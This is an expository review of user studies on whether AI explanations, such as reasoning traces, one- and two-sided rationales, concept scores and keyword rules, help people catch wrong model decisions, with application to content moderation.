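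According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), an influential 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, with more than 1,500 participants, found that people who saw explanations were more likely to accept the model's decisions even when the decisions were wrong. Zhu and colleagues describe a more hopeful result from a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people relied less on wrong predictions when the explanations were less difficult. Perhaps people often accept wrong answers because checking them takes too much effort.

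### Arguing one side or both

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who mostly couldn't work out the answers for themselves. Each of 125 high-school graduates received eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of which were correct. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

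Each participant belonged to one of five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either R1's full reasoning trace (its chain of thought), a summary of the trace, a one-sided rationale in favor of the answer, or a two-sided rationale with arguments for and against it. In the table, false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Explanation | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
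|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| One-sided rationale | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided rationale | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |

Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided rationales significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. Their figures don't support this, since false trust was highest with no explanation. One-sided rationales did lead people to accept slightly more wrong answers, but the increase for right answers was much larger. Palod and colleagues therefore seem too harsh in calling such rationales "persuasive but not informative".

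People who read reasoning traces and people who read two-sided rationales tied for the best accuracy, at 60.4 percent, compared with 53.8 percent for people who saw only the answers. The trace readers improved mostly by accepting more right answers, while the readers of two-sided rationales also rejected more wrong ones. If that difference is real, two-sided rationales would be more useful to a moderator looking for wrongful removals.

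Two-sided rationales lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points compared with no explanation, but this difference may be due to chance. A group of 25 people makes only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and even if we treat every judgement as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 7. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made several judgements and four of the eight problems each person saw were the same for everybody. The paper's main text reports no significance tests. A study would need roughly 180 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference this small. The increases of about 14 points in the acceptance of right answers are only slightly better supported. Two-sided rationales are promising, but they should be tested again with many more people.

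Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They found 83.0 percent of the one-sided rationales helpful but only 56.5 percent of the reasoning traces, even though the traces came from the model that produced the answers and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the rationales afterwards. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7 percent of the time and judged it correctly 55.8 percent of the time. They seem to have treated a confusing trace as a warning, since when they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6 percent of the answers and judged 66.7 percent correctly.

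For the landlord comment, a two-sided rationale might read: "For removal: the comment contains a threat of violence against a group. Against removal: the writer attributes the threat to their landlord and asks whether it is legal." The second sentence would alert a moderator to the quotation even if the system had missed it.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which argue against the model's advice. They reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 percent when users saw them only at times of high trust, but helped less when users always saw them. Moderators might stop reading the opposing argument if they saw it on every case.

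A more recent trial, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found a pattern similar to the one for reasoning traces. Adding explanations to a model's advice raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the researchers presented the advice. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, the overall gain should not be read as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

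### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Explanations can help less when people can already check the answer. Zhu and colleagues gave 19 undergraduates, who had all passed a placement test, answers to 40 competition-level mathematics problems. The students judged the answers correctly 83.6 percent of the time without the model's justifications and 80.9 percent with them. Each figure comes from about 150 judgements, so the gap is about four judgements, which doesn't show that the justifications did harm. The results do suggest that the justifications didn't help these students much.

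*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit in one task and none in another. In the first, 80 university students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from ChatGPT-5. The advice was right on six questions and wrong on four. In the table, "recovery" means that a student rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one.

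| What students saw with the advice | Accuracy | Followed right advice | Recovered from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Model's rationale | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Model's probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

With the model's rationales, students did better whether the model's advice was right or wrong, and they beat the model's own accuracy of 60 percent. Each group had only 20 students, but a gain of 24 points in accuracy is large enough to detect in a small study. The evidence on recovery from wrong advice is weaker. It rests on 80 judgements per group, and the paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, which is probably a copying error. Even with rationales, students failed to recover from more than half of the wrong advice.

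The second task used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. A hundred students took part, and the advice was again right 60 percent of the time. Their accuracy was 24.6 percent without advice and between 53.5 and 60.5 percent with it. Adding a rationale, a heatmap or the model's probabilities made no significant difference. Students who saw rationales recovered from 16.2 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5 percent for those who saw probabilities, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

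In a smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the model's answer and then an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after the students saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8 percent, after they saw the explanation. Their average confidence barely changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61 on a scale of 1 to 5) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. Hong and Roth's volunteers, who tried to predict a model's answers, also gained much more confidence than accuracy.

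Cohen and colleagues suggest several reasons why rationales helped with one task and not the other. An LSAT question and its rationale are both in words, so a student can compare them directly, while a puzzle solver has to turn the words back into shapes. The tasks also used different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the puzzle rationales, sometimes miscounted the shapes until the researchers told it how many there were. The experiments can't separate these causes.

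The first reason fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. But putting an explanation in words can't be enough, because the experts' explanations of the LSAT questions were also in words and helped much less. The landlord comment is like an LSAT question because the moderator can compare the rationale with a short text on the screen. This gives some reason for optimism about showing rationales to moderators, if they have time to make the comparison.

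### Better wording or better evidence

If checking takes too much effort, a platform could try to make its rationales easier to read. Zhu and colleagues tested this with three language models as readers instead of people. The models' judgements agreed moderately with the students', at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers rewrote justifications as numbered steps, in formal prose or in simpler language. They measured how well a justification helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones, which they call balanced verifiability. On school mathematics problems, every kind of rewriting lowered this measure, by as much as 0.08. On other questions the effects were mixed. Making the models sound less certain when their confidence was low didn't work well either, because the models were often confident in wrong answers.

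These results don't refute Vasconcelos and colleagues. A language model processes a dense paragraph as easily as a clear one, so saving effort can't help it as it might help a tired moderator.

Adding new information worked better. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare each justification with several alternative responses to the same problem and rewrite it to point out where they disagreed. This raised balanced verifiability by between 0.02 and 0.08. It didn't work consistently for factual questions, where they instead had a stronger model check every claim and mark the doubtful ones. That brought gains of between 0.03 and 0.09. (A platform with access to a stronger model might prefer to let it make the decision in the first place.)

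Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to produce the kind of response people prefer, may make mistakes harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong answers to school mathematics problems that the readers, again language models, had accepted when they saw no justification. The readers caught 71.7 percent of these errors when shown justifications written by one small model before preference training, and 60.2 percent when shown justifications written after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training makes all justifications more fluent and so removes clues that something is wrong. They also found that more accurate models tended to have lower verifiability.

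Evidence seems to help people too. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines how people use language models' answers to general-knowledge questions. According to *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), the study found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. Inconsistencies in a model's output also led people to rely less on wrong answers, so editing a contradiction out of a rationale may remove a useful warning.

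*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which 208 people saw a model's advice with a rationale for the verdict, an account of the model's uncertainty, or neither. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how much people relied on the model, whether its advice was right or wrong. Those who saw an explanation said they used it, often as a summary of the evidence, but the evidence itself mattered most to participants.

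For a moderator, the equivalent of a source is the full comment shown beside the policy's exact words on quoted threats. But people may not use a source even when they have it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built a tool that links each claim in a model's answer to passages in scientific papers and marks unsupported claims. They tested it on 26 researchers editing text written by a language model. With the tool, the researchers trusted the model less than they did with ordinary citations, but they didn't change its text significantly more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to limited time and a cluttered screen, which moderators would also face.

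### Trials with concept scores

Researchers have done much less to test explanations that show concepts. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the two largest recent trials, which had 705 participants in total. In one, people sorted ten emails into legitimate and fraudulent. In the other, they sorted ten photographs of sparrows into two species. One group had no help, a second saw the model's prediction, and a third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird. A fourth group could change the concepts and see whether the prediction changed.

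| Help from the model | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Showing concepts with the prediction didn't significantly improve on showing the prediction alone in either trial. However, the model was wrong about two of each person's ten items, and on the emails it got wrong, people were right 68 percent of the time with fixed concepts and 55 percent with only the prediction. This is some of the most direct evidence that concepts help people catch mistakes, but it is fragile because the difference only just reached statistical significance, and Bogani and colleagues report no similar gain for people who could also adjust the same concepts.

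People were more likely to change a concept when the model had got it wrong. In the sparrow trial, they changed 33 percent of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5 percent of those it had got right. They classified 88 percent of the birds correctly when they made at least one change and 79 percent when they made none. With emails, where it is harder to say whether a concept such as "time pressure" is present, changing concepts brought no improvement. About a third of the people who could adjust the concepts never did. Those who did may have been more careful, although that wouldn't explain why the benefit appeared only with the birds.

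"Reported speech" is probably closer to "striped chest" than to "time pressure", at least when the writer uses quotation marks. Reviewers would find it harder to agree on whether a remark is a joke.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested concept explanations on 104 people playing blackjack. When people saw the concepts behind a model's suggested moves, their accuracy rose from 84.6 to 91.0 percent with a very accurate model and from 78.1 to 81.4 percent with a less accurate one. Each group had only 13 people, and the combined result was only just significant by a fairly lenient test. Letting people correct the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy further.

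Furby and colleagues also asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to assess images of skin conditions. Their corrections often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's diagnosis. The model had learned how much weight to give each concept, and its weights apparently didn't match the doctors'.

### Trials with rules and counterfactuals

Gajcin and colleagues, who developed the GloVE rules for describing a model's policy on harmful text, tested them on 18 people from their own organization. Participants predicted whether the model would call each of ten prompts harmful. They were right 60 percent of the time with GloVE's rules and 58 percent with rules based on individual words, which isn't a significant difference. No group worked without rules, so the experiment can't show whether either kind helped. It also tested whether people could predict the model's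 decisions, not whether they could spot its wrong ones. Participants rated the GloVE rules as more useful, but the researchers acknowledge that people struggled to understand them.

A larger experiment concerned moderation itself, but the participants wrote the rules. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, asked 240 online workers to choose keywords that indicate when a model's verdict of "toxic" can be trusted. The model then acts only on comments that contain one of those keywords, and a platform can send the rest to a person. (Lai and colleagues had tried an earlier version of their model on a Reddit forum, where the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many innocent comments.)

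The model's precision (the share of flagged comments that were toxic) was higher with the workers' keywords than without them. The combination also did better than keywords alone on Wikipedia comments like those in the model's training data, but worse on Reddit comments, which differed from that data.

Workers who saw explanations, in the form of highlighted words and a list of the words the model relied on most, produced more rules per minute than workers who saw only the model's verdicts. But they did so partly by copying words from the list, and Lai and colleagues suggest encouraging people to check such rules more carefully. A keyword also can't express an exception. If a moderator had listed "put down" as a sign that the model is reliable, the system would still have removed the landlord comment without review.

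The experiment shows that people can judge where a model is reliable when they can search through many of its decisions, which a reviewer with a single case can't do. An earlier paper by Carton, Mei and Resnick, *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (2020), found that highlights on single comments didn't help people spot the model's mistakes.

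No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared concept scores, rules or counterfactuals with written rationales for the same decisions. The closest is *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which compares rules, counterfactuals, similar examples and important features with one another but not with rationales. It describes earlier results as contrasting. In one study of stock-market decisions, people over-relied on a confident but wrong model more often when they saw similar examples than when they saw rules. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, however, reports that rules and examples were both persuasive and often increased reliance on wrong predictions.

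There is even less evidence that counterfactuals help people catch wrong decisions. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed many ways to generate them but rarely test them on users. In its experiment, people estimate house prices with a model's help. The hypothesis is that counterfactuals covering a range of values will best promote understanding and increase reliance on the model. More reliance would help people only when the model's estimate was better than their own.
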